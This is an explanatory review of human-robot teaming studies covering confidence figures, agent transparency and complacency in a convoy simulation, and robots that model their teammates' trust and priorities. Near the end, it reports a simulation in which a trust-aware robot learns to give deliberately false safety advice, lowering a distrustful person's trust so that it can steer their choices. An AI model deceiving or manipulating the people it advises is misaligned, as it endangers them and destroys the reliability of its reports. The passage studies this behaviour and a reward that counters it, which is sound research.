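The cadets followed 79% of the reports from a robot that was right 80% of the time, which the researchers took as a sign of calibration. But matching the two rates is not enough, because someone who followed 80% of the reports at random, as in probability matching, would be right only 68% of the time.

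Applying the earlier formula to the cadets gives better evidence, assuming that "correct" again means wearing gear only where there was danger. When the robot gave only its verdict, the cadets followed practically all of its wrong reports and 86% of its right ones, so nearly all the reports they rejected were right. When it also gave a confidence figure, they followed about a third of the wrong reports and 90% of the right ones.

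The online workers who heard only the verdict had rejected more than 40% of the wrong reports. They may have grown suspicious of the robot because they kept the same faulty one for three missions, whereas the cadets started over in every town. A team that receives a new robot just before a mission is like the cadets, so it needs the confidence figure more.

The cadets rated their trust in the robot that offered only verdicts at about 3 out of 7, yet followed nine-tenths of its reports. The injuries that followed may explain their low trust. Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023) reanalysed the 2016 data in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* and found this kind of influence. Among people with the same robot, those whose decisions were correct 10 percentage points more often rated the robot's benevolence about 0.3 points higher out of 7. If ratings of ability respond in the same way, the cadets'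 better decisions would explain about half a point of the two-point difference in trust.

The fall in the repair score is harder to dismiss, because the score measures knowledge, not opinion. Wang and colleagues suggest that cadets who were given a confidence figure relied on it without asking where it came from, while those without one had to work out for themselves what was wrong. Later studies of complacency look at whether explanations can make people less careful. Scores were low in both conditions, so neither message was a good way to teach people about the fault.

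### When "safe" still calls for protective gear

In the cadets' task, putting the gear on and taking it off always took 20 seconds each, so c was 40 seconds. Entering a dangerous building without it added a fixed three-minute penalty, so L was 180 seconds. By the cost-loss rule, the gear was worth wearing whenever the chance of danger exceeded 40/180, or about 22%.

Suppose the robot reports with 70% confidence that a café is safe. The chance of danger is then 30%, so a cadet who goes in unprotected loses an average of 54 seconds (0.30 × 180). Wearing the gear takes 40 seconds. The cadet should therefore wear it despite the "safe" report, and should do the same whenever the robot reports "safe" with less than 78% confidence.

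Wang and colleagues suggested in 2016 that people might learn a rule of thumb, such as not following the robot when its confidence is below 75%. That rule works well for "safe" reports, where 75% is close to the right cut-off, but it would work badly for warnings. If the robot is 60% confident that a building is dangerous, a person using the rule would ignore the warning and walk unprotected into a building that probably contains a threat. A better rule is to convert every report into a chance of danger before deciding what to do.

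Wearing gear in all fifteen buildings, at 40 seconds each, would have used the whole ten minutes allowed for the mission. Believing every report was no better, because three missed threats would have added nine minutes, and putting on gear for the robot's real warnings would have added more.

With the illustrative sensors and these gear and penalty times, the confidence figure can save a teammate 36 minutes over 1,000 buildings. The camera shows nobody in 780 of them, but 60 of those contain gunmen. The microphone contradicts the camera in 108 of the 780, including 36 of the 60 with gunmen, and a teammate needs the confidence figure to identify those 108. Wearing gear in them takes 72 minutes and avoids 108 minutes of penalties.

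The gear is unnecessary in 72 of the 108 buildings. The study's measure would count wearing it there as an incorrect decision, even though wearing it was the better bet. A cadet who followed the 22% rule perfectly could therefore score lower on correct decisions than one who took more risks. The measure gives both kinds of error equal weight, although going without needed gear is worse than wearing it unnecessarily, both in the simulation and in a real search.

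The 22% rule minimises the average time, but the cadets had a deadline to meet. With one building left and 100 seconds to spare, a cadet should wear the gear however small the risk, because there is time for the 40 seconds it takes, while a 180-second penalty would make the mission fail. With 30 seconds to spare, the mission could succeed only if the cadet went without the gear. In a real building, where L is a death, a deadline would seldom justify going without it.

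### When the confidence figure fails

A low confidence figure is useful only if it tends to appear when the robot is wrong, and the researchers made sure that it did in these experiments. Gurney and colleagues explain that the sensor readings in the 2016 experiment followed a script, so everyone with the same robot got the same sequence of right and wrong reports. The results show that people can make good use of a confidence figure that drops when the robot is wrong, but not that a real robot's figure would drop at those times.

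It can fail to do so in several ways. If a robot had a camera but no microphone, it would have nothing to check the camera against. With the illustrative error rates, it would be 92% confident that each building where the camera showed nobody was safe, including those where the camera had missed a gunman. Even with a microphone, 24 of the 60 gunmen whom the camera missed would be keeping quiet, and the robot would be 96% confident that their buildings were safe. A confidence of 96% allows for some errors of this kind, but the teammate can't tell which buildings the robot has got wrong.

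The software can also be wrong about its own sensors. Suppose it assumes that the camera misses 3% of gunmen when the true figure is 30%. At the doctor's office, the robot would calculate a 95% chance that the building was safe when the real chance was two in three. A cadet using the 78% cut-off would go in without gear, and nothing in the robot's message would reveal the mistake.

A teammate who knew that the camera was unreliable could allow for it, but the cadets who heard confidence figures were less able to name the faulty parts. A robot could give both pieces of information, for example "safe, 67% confident; the camera saw nobody, but the microphone picked up a suspicious conversation", though none of the robots in these experiments did. Wang and colleagues cite an older study of risk in which people gave numbers less weight when they also got anecdotal evidence, so a vivid detail about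 a conversation might distract from the percentage, and the longer message would take more time to read.

### Promises to improve

Half of the cadets' robots admitted each mistake after it came to light and promised to update their algorithms back at base. The promise had no significant effect on the cadets' trust, how well they felt they understood the robot, how many of its reports they followed or the quality of their decisions. When the robot gave no confidence figures, trust was slightly higher with the promise (3.13) than without it (2.86), but the difference could have been due to chance. When it did give them, trust was about 5.1 with or without the promise.

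Wang and colleagues point out that the cadets never saw the promise kept, because each robot left after one mission. The apology was also no use to a cadet who had just met a gunman in a building the robot had called safe. That cadet already knew the robot had been wrong, and needed to know whether to believe its next report.

The robot's appearance mattered even less. Half of the robots looked like dogs, and the researchers had expected cadets to trust these more. After the first mission, cadets trusted the dog-like robots less than the machine-like ones (3.58 versus 4.39), but appearance made no significant difference from the second mission on.

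The 2018 paper suggests that the software could lower its confidence in the camera each time the camera missed a gunman, which would be more useful than an apology. For example, it might start as though the camera had already missed one of ten gunmen. Three more misses in a row would raise the estimated miss rate to four in 13, or 31%. The software's later "safe" reports would then carry lower confidence, so the teammate would know to be more careful without hearing about algorithms.

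### A robot that learns during the mission

A robot that changes its behaviour as it learns is harder to predict. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Human-Robot Teams* (Pynadath, Gurney and Wang, 2022) studied a scout robot that used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a robot's choices according to the rewards they bring. The robot had no ready-made model of its sensors that it could use to calculate a confidence figure.

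The software instead summarised the robot's current behaviour as a decision tree, a series of questions about the sensor readings that leads to a recommendation. The path through the tree gave the reason for each recommendation, such as traces of dangerous chemicals. After a mistake, any changes to the tree showed what the robot had learned.

In one example, the robot admits that it was wrong about the unemployment office and says it has updated its model, but adds that it will give the same recommendation if it gets the same readings again. This warning is more helpful than the promise the cadets heard, because the teammate now knows that the robot may repeat the mistake and can watch for it in the next building.

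The experiment gave 148 online workers a single mission of 45 buildings. The robot made five mistakes, two of them deadly and three harmless. One group got only the robot's verdicts, a second also got its reasons, and a third got verdicts, reasons and reports of what the robot had learned. According to Gurney and colleagues, the third group followed more recommendations and made more correct decisions than either of the others.

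People seemed to follow more recommendations mainly because they accepted advice to go without gear more often. This advice was usually right, so accepting it saved time, but it is deadly when wrong. With a robot that missed more threats, accepting it as readily would be dangerous unless the explanations also helped people spot the misses. The overall rise in correct decisions doesn't show whether people got better at avoiding the two deadly mistakes.

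A robot might adapt its explanations to people who trust it too much or too little, if it could recognise them early. Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions*, compared two ways to recognise them, using data from the 2016 experiment, the cadets and the learning robot. The first used answers to a questionnaire about trust in other people, such as whether most people keep their promises, and the second used what participants did in the first few buildings.

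The questionnaire did not predict how often people followed the robot in the first two datasets. In the third, people who scored one point higher followed about 5% fewer recommendations, the reverse of the expected pattern. Early behaviour was a better predictor. People who followed the learning robot's advice at the building after its first mistake followed about 19 percentage points more of its later recommendations than those who did not. Among the cadets, the first decision made a difference of only 4 points, and behaviour over the whole first mission did not predict how often they followed the robot later.

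Teammates' early behaviour therefore gives a robot some idea of whether they will follow its advice, but doesn't show whether they should. A teammate who ignores the first few reports may be careless, or may have noticed that the camera doesn't work. If the robot gave more persuasive explanations in both cases, it could talk a teammate who had noticed the fault out of a justified doubt.

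## A convoy supervisor shown an agent's reasoning

In the simulated town, people learned about danger only from the robot. A convoy supervisor usually also has a map, radio messages and a view of the road, and so may have information that the software lacks. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments at the US Army Research Laboratory. They tested whether supervisors use that information to overrule bad advice, and whether showing them the software's reasoning helps.

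The participants were students and local people recruited through the University of Central Florida, with an average age of 21. Each supervised three simulated vehicles: their own crewed vehicle, an unmanned ground vehicle and a drone. The convoy followed a planned route through a town, and icons on a map marked possible hazards such as a bomb, a sniper or dense fog. Near each hazard, a software agent called RoboLeader suggested a change of route, which the participant accepted or rejected. Participants also had to watch the vehicles' cameras for threats, answer questions from command and read a new message about every 30 seconds, with some messages meant for other units.

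RoboLeader made 18 suggestions over three half-hour missions, and six were wrong. Command told participants by message whether a hazard was still there or had cleared, so anyone who read and remembered the messages could catch the errors. Each time a participant accepted a wrong suggestion, Wright and colleagues counted it as a sign of complacency, which means going along with a machine without checking it enough.

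### Three levels of transparency

The laboratory based its messages on the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, which Jessie Chen and others there published in 2014. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on around them. The engineer Mica Endsley divides it into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. The model matches each of these with information an agent can disclose. The examples in the table are illustrative.

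| Level | What the agent discloses | Example for a convoy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its goals and what it is doing | I suggest leaving the planned road for the northern one. |
| 2 | Its reasons | Someone has reported a bomb on the planned road. |
| 3 | What it expects, and how uncertain it is | The detour should add five minutes. I put the chance that the bomb is still there at 60%. |

The levels build on each other, since a person who doesn't know about the bomb can't do much with the 60% figure. The model classifies information but doesn't cover how much of it a busy person can use, which the convoy experiments were designed to measure.

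Wright and colleagues tested mainly the second level. One group of 20 saw only a notice that RoboLeader recommended a change of route. A second group also saw the reason, such as a potential bomb. A third saw the reason and how many hours ago RoboLeader had received the report. Wright and colleagues call this third message the most transparent, but it contained no forecast or estimate of confidence, so neither experiment tested the kind of figure that had helped people in the town search.

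### When people saw only their own route

In the first experiment, with 60 people, the map showed hazards on the planned route but nothing about the alternative. The researchers told participants that the alternative was at least as safe.

| First experiment (averages per person) | Notice only | With reason | With reason and age of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
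| Right suggestions rejected (of 12) | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Correct decisions (of 18) | 14.1 | 15.7 | 14.7 |
| Sensitivity to wrong suggestions (d′) | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| People who accepted no wrong suggestion (of 20) | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| Trust in the agent (12 to 84) | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |

The d′ figures are rough estimates from the group averages, where rejecting a wrong suggestion counts as a hit and rejecting a correct one counts as a false alarm.

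When they weren't shown the agent's reasoning, people accepted 54% of its wrong suggestions. Six of the 20 participants raised the average by accepting all six wrong suggestions, which suggests that they had stopped checking. The other 14 accepted about 35%.

Giving the reason cut wrong acceptances to 19%, which is surprising because the reason repeated what the map icon already showed. It may have worked as a reminder, since someone who reads "dense fog" while deciding is more likely to recall that command has just reported the fog gone.

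Adding the age of the report brought wrong acceptances back up to 44%. The number of correct decisions also fell, from 15.7 to 14.7, but chance could explain that smaller change.

The participants who saw only the reason supervised RoboLeader best, but they trusted it least and rated it less usable than the other two groups did. A designer who chose the message that made users trust the agent most would therefore have picked one that led to worse supervision.

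### When people also saw the alternative

The second experiment used 60 new participants and the same three levels of message. The map now showed hazards on both routes, so RoboLeader gave longer reasons that listed every hazard with a weight, for example a potential bomb (high), a potential sniper (medium) and dense fog (low). The third group also saw the age of each report.

| Second experiment (averages per person) | Notice only | With reasons | With reasons and age of reports |
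|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Right suggestions rejected (of 12) | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |
| Correct decisions (of 18) | 13.2 | 13.3 | 13.4 |
| Sensitivity to wrong suggestions (d′) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| People who accepted no wrong suggestion (of 20) | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Trust in the agent (12 to 84) | 51.0 | 51.8 | 52.0 |

The reasons now made almost no difference. Wrong acceptances rose again when people saw the age of the reports, but with only 20 people in each group, the increase could be due to chance.

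Even the group shown no reasons accepted only 17% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 54% in the first experiment. But these participants also rejected 31% of the right suggestions, up from 7%, and made slightly fewer correct decisions overall. Their d′ was about the same as before, so they had become more willing to reject advice without getting much better at telling good advice from bad. This makes it doubtful that the results are strong evidence that knowing more about the surroundings reduces complacency, as Wright and colleagues conclude.

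The researchers acknowledge that the map probably caused this result. It showed one hazard on the planned route and two on the alternative, so people had more reasons to reject the alternative. The researchers warn that this makes the two experiments hard to compare. A fairer test would have shown equal numbers of hazards on both roads, or also shown what was good about the alternative.

Some people may have benefited from the reasons more than others. Participants with low scores on a questionnaire about complacency towards machines caught more of the wrong suggestions than high scorers, but only in the two groups that saw reasons. If that holds up, explanations mostly help people who are already inclined to check. But only five people in the middle group had low scores, and scores on the same questionnaire had predicted nothing in the first experiment.

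### Why the age of the report did harm

A report's age ought to help, since old information is more likely to be out of date. But nobody had told the participants how to use it, and Wright and colleagues blame the resulting ambiguity. A report's age is hard to interpret without knowing how long each hazard lasts. If half of the remaining fog banks lift every two hours, fog reported four hours ago has only a 25% chance of still being there, but a bomb reported four hours ago is probably still there. Participants who were unsure what the age meant may have left the decision to the agent.

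Overload is another possibility. In *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Complacent Behavior*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) examined eye movements in the convoy task and concluded that people shown no reasoning were probably complacent, while those shown the most were more likely overwhelmed by the amount or type of information.

Other measures from the first experiment suggest that participants were not overloaded. They rated their overall workload at about 65 out of 100 with the notice alone, 65 with the reason and 61 with the age added, differences that chance could explain. The group that saw the age felt less rushed and less frustrated than the group that saw the reason alone. It also spotted as many threats on the cameras and did better on questions about the people and vehicles it had passed.

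The pattern looks more like a shift of attention than overload. These participants trusted RoboLeader more, and may have left the route to it while they watched the street. Wright and colleagues also suggest this trade-off. The second experiment gives overload more support, because the group with the longest messages spotted about 40 threats, compared with 48 for the group that saw reasons without ages. However, the group with the longest messages did not report a higher workload.

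The evidence on effort is confusing. *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect on Operator Workload* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2016) links greater effort to more complacent behaviour. According to the 2017 report's discussion of the first experiment, effort also rose with the amount of reasoning, but the ratings printed there fell slightly, from 76 with the notice alone to 71 and 72 with reasons.

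A third explanation, that accepting a suggestion is easier than rejecting it, can't account for the wrong acceptances. In many systems a suggestion takes effect unless someone objects, so a distracted person accepts it by doing nothing. With RoboLeader, by contrast, the convoy stayed on its planned route if a participant did not acknowledge a suggestion within 15 seconds. After an acknowledgement, the simulation paused until the participant chose, so there was no time pressure on the choice. A fixed habit of agreeing can't account for the wrong acceptances either, since people in the second experiment rejected suggestions freely.

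Accepting the agent's suggestion was also the sensible choice for anyone in the first experiment who had missed command's message. Two-thirds of the suggestions were right, and the suggested route was always at least as safe as the original. Accepting a wrong suggestion therefore meant only a needless detour, while rejecting a right one could send the convoy into a sniper's line of fire. Some of what the researchers counted as complacency may have been reasonable caution by people who were watching the cameras when the message arrived.

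The data therefore count against inertia in both experiments and against overload in the first. They can't separate the effect of ambiguity from that of the amount of information, because including the report's age increased both. An experiment could separate them by giving two groups the same message and teaching only one group what the age implies for each hazard.

### What a person who only approves adds

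Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens rank automation on ten levels, from a machine that offers no help to one that acts without human involvement. RoboLeader is at the fifth level, where the machine acts only if a person approves. At the sixth, a machine acts unless a person vetoes the action in time. Both levels formally include a person in the decision, but how much that person contributes depends on whether they still check the machine's proposals.

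A supervisor who accepted all of RoboLeader's suggestions would have made 12 correct decisions out of 18. In the first experiment, the actual supervisors averaged 14.1 when RoboLeader gave no reasons and 15.7 when it did. In the second, they averaged about 13.3. Even the best group therefore made fewer than four more correct decisions over 90 minutes than if they had accepted every suggestion.

Whether those extra correct decisions were worth having depends on how bad each kind of error is. In the first experiment, a supervisor who accepted everything would have taken 18 detours. The group that saw the reason took about 12, but on average 1.1 of the detours it rejected were needed to avoid a real hazard. If the alternative road is safe, a supervisor who approves everything does better than the best group in the experiment when meeting a hazard is more than about 5.4 times as bad as taking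 a detour, and meeting a bomb would be far worse than that.

Approving every suggestion is a good policy only if the agent errs towards caution. RoboLeader suggested a change of route at every marked hazard, so participants never had to notice a danger that it had missed. The experiments therefore tested what alarm researchers call compliance, which is following the agent's advice, but not reliance, which is assuming that all is well when the agent gives no warning. A supervisor used to approving the agent's suggestions may also stop looking for threats when it makes none.

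The agent was also wrong unusually often, in one suggestion out of three. This gave participants good reason to stay alert, yet many still let errors through. Wright and colleagues cite earlier research in which consistently reliable systems made people more complacent. If an agent is wrong once in 100 suggestions, its supervisor may go for weeks without finding an error, and a log of 99 correct approvals looks the same whether or not the supervisor checked them. A commander could test whether the supervisor is checking by occasionally inserting a suggestion known to be wrong, as the experimenters did, with a safeguard to stop it from taking effect.

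Removing the errors that only the supervisor can catch would be better still. Participants were useful mainly because they had read messages from command that RoboLeader's advice did not reflect. If the software received the same messages, it could withdraw the suggestion itself. Where that isn't possible, the agent could report a finding instead of recommending a route, for example that someone reported fog on the planned road four hours ago and that it has no later information. The supervisor would then have to choose the route, and would know to look for later messages about the fog.

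### Who has the last word

The laboratory later studied what happens when the person corrects the robot and the robot responds. Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues (2022), in *Bidirectional Communications in Human–Agent Teaming*, had 32 young adults guard a road while a simulated robot searched a building across from them. The participants reported armed people, suspicious vehicles and other traffic to the robot. The robot's screen displayed its goal, priority and expected loss, along with its understanding of the participant's goal.

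When someone entered the area, the robot asked the participant whether it had correctly identified the person and what they were doing. The participant confirmed this or picked a correction from a list. For the 15 people who used the "directive" robot, the exchange ended there. The other 17 used the "nondirective" robot, which then said whether it agreed. Each participant did one session with light traffic, in which someone or something new appeared about every 10 seconds, and one with heavy traffic, in which this happened about every 5 seconds.

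The reply seems to have slowed participants down when the road was busy. In heavy traffic, people with the nondirective robot took 6.0 seconds to identify an armed person, while the others took 4.0 seconds. In light traffic, both groups took about 4 seconds. The nondirective group also identified fewer of the armed people in heavy traffic (77% versus 86%), but chance could explain that gap. The groups showed no such difference for suspicious vehicles, which participants could recognise at a glance.

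The measures of workload gave conflicting results. Overall ratings were almost identical, at 52 and 53 out of 100, and people with the directive robot reported slightly more physical demand. Eye measurements suggested that the nondirective robot was more demanding, since its users blinked for longer and, in heavy traffic, shifted their gaze more often. Wright and colleagues suggest that feedback from the robot made people feel more competent, so they didn't notice the extra work. If so, a team that relied on its members to report overload would find out too late.

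People did not lose trust in a robot that contradicted them, though Wright and colleagues had expected them to. The robot's style also made no difference to people's awareness of what it was doing. With so few people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on trust or awareness.

The two robots asked the same questions, but one also sent an extra message that its user had to read, so "style" is a misleading name for the difference between them. The experiment measured the burden of a reply more than the effect of a friendly or commanding manner. It also left out the main benefit a reply could have, because the participants' answers had no effect on how the simulation turned out. On a real search, a robot that had seen a rifle its teammate had overlooked would have good reason to disagree, even if doing so took two seconds.

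## A search robot that models its teammate's trust and priorities

RoboLeader's suggestions did not account for how much a supervisor trusted it or what the supervisor cared about most. Researchers at the University of Michigan, working with the US Air Force Research Laboratory, have built software that estimates both and uses the estimates to choose its advice. This may make the advice suit the person better, but the software can also score false advice higher than true advice.

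### The task

*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) describes a task in which a participant plays a soldier who has 25 minutes to search 40 sites in a simulated town for gunmen. At each site, a drone scans first and displays the probability of a threat. A separate program, the recommender, then advises the participant either to send in an armoured robot for protection or to go in without it. The participant also sees the average search time for each option and makes the final decision.

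The armoured robot takes about 15 seconds to deploy, and a participant who meets a gunman without it loses 5 points of health. Gunmen occupy 23 of the sites, so a participant who never used the robot would lose 115 points, while one who always used it would spend about ten minutes deploying it.

The recommender also has prior information about how likely a threat is at each site, which the participant never sees. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), by the same four researchers, explains that this makes the person and the machine depend on each other. The hidden information also makes the advice harder to interpret. If the drone displays 30% and the recommender advises using the armoured robot, the participant can't tell whether the site is more dangerous than the scan suggests or the recommender puts more weight on health.

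That weight, w, is a number between 0 and 1, and the weight on time is 1 − w. In the group's simulations, meeting a threat unprotected reduces health by 10 units, and using the armoured robot takes 10 units of time. Protection is then worth the time when the probability of a threat is above (1 − w)/w, which is the cost-loss ratio written in terms of priorities. A weight of 0.9 gives a cut-off of 11%, and a weight of 0.7 gives 43%. At 0.5 the cut-off is 100%, so a recommender that weighed health and time equally would have no reason to advise protection.

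### Trust as a running score

The recommender also needs to predict whether the participant will take its advice, so it keeps an estimate of their trust. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) introduced the method, which represents trust as a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. Good experiences with the machine add to α and bad ones add to β. The predicted trust is the mean of the distribution, α/(α + β).

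For example, a person might start with α = 8 and β = 2, so the mean is 0.80. The machine then gives one bad recommendation, and for this person a failure has a weight of 3. That raises β to 5 and lowers the mean to 8/13, or about 0.62. If each good recommendation adds 1 to α, the machine needs 12 in a row to bring the mean back to 0.80.

The same failure lowers trust less after a long partnership. With α = 80 and β = 20, the mean is again 0.80, but a failure of weight 3 lowers it only to 0.78. Trust therefore settles over time, though not necessarily at a level that matches the machine's accuracy. With these weights, trust in a machine that was right 80% of the time would settle at about 0.57, because each failure counts three times as much as a success.

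Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who had rated their trust after each of 100 trials with simulated surveillance drones. The software fitted the starting values and the two weights to each person, using their first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. The model's typical error was 0.07 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 and 0.14 for two older models. For most people, failures did weigh more than successes.

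The model fit some people poorly. Guo and Yang called one group "oscillators", because their trust swung widely, and another "disbelievers", because their trust stayed close to zero. In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) found similar groups among 45 people who searched 100 simulated houses. The typical error was larger, at 0.13. The disbelievers had expected less of automation before they began.

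All these participants rated their trust on request, and in the 40-site task the mission clock stopped each time. Soldiers could not do this in a real search. The error of Guo and Yang's model rose from 0.059 when it received a rating every two trials to 0.085 when it received one only every 25. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, reject pop-up questions during dangerous missions and suggest inferring trust from behaviour. In their experiment, 22 people each worked with two robots, and changes in trust were associated with how closely a person's movements matched those of the robot they used most. That signal would be hard to read in a collapsed building, where rubble also affects how people move.

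### Good advice that counts as a failure

In the 40-site task, the software counts a recommendation as good if following it turned out at least as well, by the person's own priorities, as doing the opposite. This rating depends partly on luck because it is based on results.

For a person with a weight of 0.9 on health, the cut-off is 11%, so the recommender is right to advise protection at a site with a 20% chance of a threat. But four times out of five there is no threat, and the advice counts as a failure. If every site were like this one, and failures again counted three times as much as successes, trust would settle at about 0.08.

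Bhat and colleagues found a similar effect in their 2024 simulations. When the simulated person and the recommender were both extremely cautious, trust ended up very low even though their priorities matched. Real people may judge more fairly than the simulated person did, especially if they can see the drone's percentage. Still, some soldiers in the Gulf lost confidence in the M8A1 in much the same way.

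### Learning priorities from choices

The recommender uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer the participant's priorities from their choices. It assumes that the participant follows its advice with a probability equal to their trust, and otherwise usually picks the option that better suits their own priorities.

As a simplified example, suppose there are only two kinds of participant. At a certain site, a cautious one deciding alone would use the armoured robot 90% of the time and a hurried one 20% of the time. The recommender assigns each kind a 50% probability, sets trust at 0.5 and advises going without protection, but the participant sends in the armoured robot. A cautious person would do this 45% of the time (0.5 × 0.9) and a hurried one 10% of the time (0.5 × 0.2), so the probability that this participant is cautious rises from 50% to 82%.

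If the participant had accepted the advice, the probability would have fallen only to 38%. Acceptance is weaker evidence because a cautious person may also accept advice out of trust. The real software does the same calculation over the whole range of possible weights.

The calculation accounts only for trust, two priorities and some randomness. If a participant sent in the armoured robot because they had heard a shot, the software would still record a preference for safety.

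### When adopting a person's priorities helped

In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat and colleagues compared three versions of the recommender. The first had fixed priorities and assumed that the participant shared them. The second learned the participant's priorities but used them only to predict trust and behaviour, and still based its advice on its own. The third learned the participant's priorities and adopted them. Every participant completed one mission with each version.

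The researchers ran this comparison twice, with different students. For the first 30, the software started from an estimate based on earlier participants, who had cared more about health than time. For the other 24, it started by treating every weight as equally likely.

| Average per mission | Assumes shared priorities | Learns only to predict | Adopts priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Informed start (30 people)** | | | |
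| Trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Recommendations followed (of 40) | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Team performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| **Uninformed start (24 people)** | | | |
| Trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations followed (of 40) | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

With the informed start, adopting the participant's priorities made no reliable difference to any of these measures. With the uninformed start, it clearly raised trust and agreement, while learning the priorities only to predict behaviour had almost no effect. Chance could explain the differences in team performance in both experiments.

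The benefit in the second experiment depended on how poorly the other two versions suited the participants. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) reports early results from 12 students. In that study, the uniform starting assumption also set the priorities of the versions that did not adapt. It gives health an average weight of 0.5, and in the simulations a robot with that weight never advised protection. More than half of the sites held gunmen, so participants had good reason to distrust advice to go without it. The first experiment suggests that a sensible fixed weight would have worked as well as adapting. But Bhat and colleagues argue that a good starting estimate was available only because the students were so alike, and that a more varied group would be harder to predict.

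One result from the first experiment also counted against adaptation. Participants said they were less willing to rely on the version that adopted their priorities than on the one that assumed shared priorities (3.7 versus 4.3 out of 7). The researchers suggest this was because small adjustments made the adaptive version's advice less predictable. But they compared the versions on seven measures. If these were independent, at least one would show a difference by chance about 30% of the time.

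### Why higher trust did not improve the search

Participants could search well without the recommender because the drone's percentage and the search times usually gave them enough information to decide. Bhat and colleagues conclude in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* that people made much the same choices whichever version of the recommender they had. Agreement rose because the recommender's advice had moved closer to those choices.

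Participants in the second experiment felt less frustrated with the version that adopted their priorities, and they rated their workload at 31 out of 100, compared with 38 and 40 for the other two versions. But a person who trusts a machine because it recommends what they would have done anyway has learned little about whether its advice is good. A harder test would hide the drone's percentage so that participants would need the recommender's information.

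In the 2024 simulations, mismatched priorities reduced trust mainly where threats were common. Simulated people kept more of their trust in a recommender with different priorities when 30% of sites held a threat than when 70% did. One likely reason is that risky advice usually turns out well where threats are rare. A team in a town with few threats could therefore come to trust a reckless recommender and not discover the problem until someone was shot.

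### How false advice becomes the best choice

Software that predicts how people will respond to advice can also exploit those predictions. Guo, Shi and Yang demonstrated this in a simulation based on Wang and colleagues' town, described in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (2021). A robot scans 15 sites and advises a person whether to wear protective gear at each. The person has only a rougher estimate of the danger, based on earlier intelligence.

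The researchers compared two assumptions about what people do when they don't trust the robot. Under "disuse", they ignore its advice and decide independently. Under "reverse psychology", they do the opposite of what it recommends.

The simulation combines health and time into a single cost. The cost of entering a dangerous site is 61 units with the gear and 110 without it. For a safe site, it is 50 with the gear and 6 without it. At a site with a 90% chance of a threat, the average cost is therefore about 60 units with the gear and about 100 without it.

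Suppose the person's trust is 0.3 and the robot assumes reverse psychology. If it honestly recommends the gear, it expects the person to wear it 30% of the time, for an average penalty of 88 (0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 100). If it falsely recommends going without, it expects the person to wear the gear 70% of the time, for an average penalty of 72, which is 16 units lower.

It also makes the next piece of false advice more effective. The person probably meets a threat, remembers that the robot advised against the gear, and trusts it less. With α = 30, β = 70 and a failure weight of 20, trust falls from 0.30 to 0.25, and the robot now expects the person to do the opposite of what it advises 75% of the time. In the simulation, the robot tried to lower trust when it was already low, and even when it was slightly above 0.5. Nobody had programmed the robot to deceive, but its score was based on health and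 time, and low trust gave it a dependable way to control the person.

### Paying the robot to earn trust

Guo and colleagues corrected this by adding a reward for trust. The robot earns it whenever its recommendation matches what is at the site. The reward is about 30 units at the first site, 6 at the fifth and almost nothing at the last.

At the 90% site, honest advice earns the trust reward nine times out of ten and false advice one time in ten. If this is the first site, honesty is therefore worth 24 units more, which outweighs the 16 gained by deceiving the person. At the last site, almost no trust reward is left, and the robot still gives false advice if trust is low.

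The table shows average results over 10,000 simulated missions in which trust started at 0.33 and the robot's sensors were accurate.

| What the robot assumes distrustful people do | Trust reward | Mission cost if people do the opposite | Mission cost if people decide independently | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The opposite | No | 768 | 809 | 0.22 |
| The opposite | Yes | 833 | 763 | 0.35 |
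| Decide independently | No | 878 | 711 | 0.48 |
| Decide independently | Yes | 877 | 713 | 0.48 |

If distrustful people really did the opposite of what the robot recommended, deceiving them would lower the mission's cost, and the trust reward would raise it by about 8%. If they decided independently, deception would raise the cost. The trust reward would remove about half of that increase, while giving the robot the right assumption about their behavior would remove all of it. When trust started at 0.67, the reward hardly changed the mission's cost.

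The Michigan experiments suggest that the reverse-psychology assumption is wrong for most people. In the experiment with the uninformed start, average trust in the robot version that assumed shared priorities was 0.42. If people had done the opposite whenever they distrusted it, they would have followed about 17 of its 40 recommendations, but they followed 28. The cadets in the simulated town likewise followed most reports from a robot they distrusted.

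No experiment has yet shown that the trust reward stops the robot from deceiving real people. Bhat and colleagues used both the reward and the reverse-psychology assumption with 45 participants in 2022, but had no comparison group without the reward.

### Limiting the price of trust

Designers also need to know how large to make the trust reward. If it is too small, the robot may still deceive people, and if it is too large, the robot may neglect the mission. *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023) offers a way to cap the loss in mission performance.

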